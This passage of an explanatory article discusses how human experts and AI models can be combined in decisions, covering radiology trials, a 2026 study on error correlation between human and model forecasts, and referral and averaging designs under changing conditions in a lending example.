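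The average may be slightly too pessimistic, because picking the better of two measured scores favours whichever score was raised by luck. The experiments predate current AI systems, and many used students or online workers on artificial tasks. The pattern is more useful than the exact figures, since it suggests that giving the final say to the less accurate party usually reduces accuracy.

A later experiment with professional radiologists helps explain why. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

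A different division of labour worked better in a randomised trial of Swedish breast-cancer screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on about 106,000 women in the MASAI trial. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other, an AI system assigned most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the usual procedure, and did 44% fewer readings. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from the marks and how much from the assignment, and it tested only one system under one set of conditions.

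### Whether the combination survives change

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, July 2026) examines when an expert can safely use a model whose accuracy on the task is uncertain. If the expert knew exactly how the model's predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them would help. In the paper, the expert knows only the minimum strength of that relation and wants a rule that improves on their own forecast whatever the true strength is.

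They find that this depends on whether the expert and the model make the same mistakes. In their main mathematical model, a rule that adds a positive weight on the model's prediction is sure to help only if

γ < δ(1 − R²)

where δ is the smallest covariance between the model's prediction and the truth that the expert considers possible, γ is the largest possible covariance between their errors, and R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the expert's own forecast explains. Suppose δ is 0.5. If the expert explains 40% of the variation, γ must be below 0.3, and if the expert explains 80%, it must be below 0.1. A good expert can therefore rely on an uncertain model only if they share few errors. If their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any positive δ is enough.

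Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of two OpenAI models. On 181 ForecastBench questions, the correlation between human errors and GPT-5's errors was 0.96. On 43 social-science survey experiments, where the task was to forecast effect sizes, the correlation between human errors and GPT-5-mini's errors was 0.22. Telling the models to predict the opposite of what typical forecasters would say lowered the correlation to 0.50 on the ForecastBench questions and to −0.34 on the survey experiments. The other instructions in their main results changed it little.

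The figure of 0.96 should be read with caution. The human forecasts had an average squared error of 0.514, about twice what answering 50% to every question would have produced. Forecasters' errors on yes-or-no questions also tend to be correlated because each error is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered close to 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if they used entirely different information.

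Byun and Wilder tested the effect of change more directly with a weighted combination of the human and model forecasts. They fitted the weights on all topics but one, then tested them on the topic left out. For comparison, they also fitted weights on half of the cases from that topic and tested them on the other half. The table shows the average squared error for some of the topics.

| Topic left out | Weights from other topics | Weights from the same topic |
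|---|---|---|
| Prices (ForecastBench) | 0.178 | 0.343 |
| Prediction markets (ForecastBench) | 0.170 | 0.137 |
| Immigration attitudes (surveys) | 0.0029 | 0.0005 |
| Credibility of sexual-misconduct claims (surveys) | 0.0205 | 0.0133 |
| Gender norms (surveys) | 0.0140 | 0.0144 |

Weights fitted to other topics transferred well to some topics and badly to others. On immigration attitudes, they produced about six times the error of weights fitted to the topic itself. They did better on prices, perhaps because the other topics supplied more training data. The individual figures are uncertain because there were only 43 survey experiments across ten topics. Applying weights to a new topic also differs from applying them to a later year.

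Byun and Wilder also looked for a warning sign that doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They measured how the relation between the human and model forecasts differed from topic to topic. Large differences sometimes coincided with changes in error, but not consistently, so a lender couldn't rely on such a measure to detect when a division of labour between its model and its officers had stopped working.

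### Three designs under changing conditions

A fixed weighted average is the simplest way to combine an expert and a model. Suppose a model's default forecasts have a typical error of 1 percentage point, an expert's have a typical error of 2, and the two don't tend to err in the same direction. The best average gives the model 80% of the weight. The table shows what happens if a change in conditions triples the model's error.

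| | Typical error before (points) | Typical error after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Expert alone | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Average with 80% on the model | 0.89 | 2.43 |
| Average with the best weights for each period | 0.89 | 1.66 |

After the change, the fixed average is less accurate than the expert but more accurate than the model alone. It also protects against an expert who overreacts. However, someone has to notice the change and know the new errors before choosing better weights. Averaging also helps less when the expert's and model's errors are correlated. If that correlation were 0.5 before the change, the best weight on the expert would be zero.

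Letting the model decide and refer unusual cases to an expert saves more of the expert's time. How well this works when conditions change depends on which cases the system treats as unusual. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples refers all self-employed applicants because the model's training cases include fewer of them. If their number rises from 200 to 500 per 1,000, the officers have to review two and a half times as many applications, even though the model's risk estimates still hold. If mass layoffs instead raise the risk of salaried applicants from 2% to 12%, their applications look the same as before, so the model still decides all 800 and the officers see none of them. Drift detection based on inputs misses this change for the same reason.

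De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues describe two versions of this design. When a case belongs to a type on which experts have agreed in the past, one version sends it to an expert and the other uses a model that copies the experts' old decisions. The two behave alike while conditions stay the same, but after a change the experts can adapt their decisions and the model cannot. Sending these cases to experts is therefore safer when conditions may change, provided that the experts learn of the change.

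The third design, in which an expert decides every case with the model's advice, gives the expert the best chance to notice something new. A loan officer who hears about layoffs at a local factory can ask applicants where they work, long before the first defaults. The hotline staff used their access to the call and the records in a similar way. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Chiang and Yin that found people tended to rely too much on a model for cases unlike its training data. Under stable conditions, a less accurate expert can also make a good model's decisions worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found.

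In ordinary times, the referral design is a reasonable choice for the lender if the model is more accurate than the loan officers. The lender should also send officers a random sample of ordinary applications, so that someone reviews cases the model rates as safe. Officers should record their own estimate before they see the model's score, and give a reason for each override. If several of them cite layoffs at the same factory, the lender can adjust the risk estimate for all applicants who work there, instead of leaving each officer to guess how much the layoffs matter.
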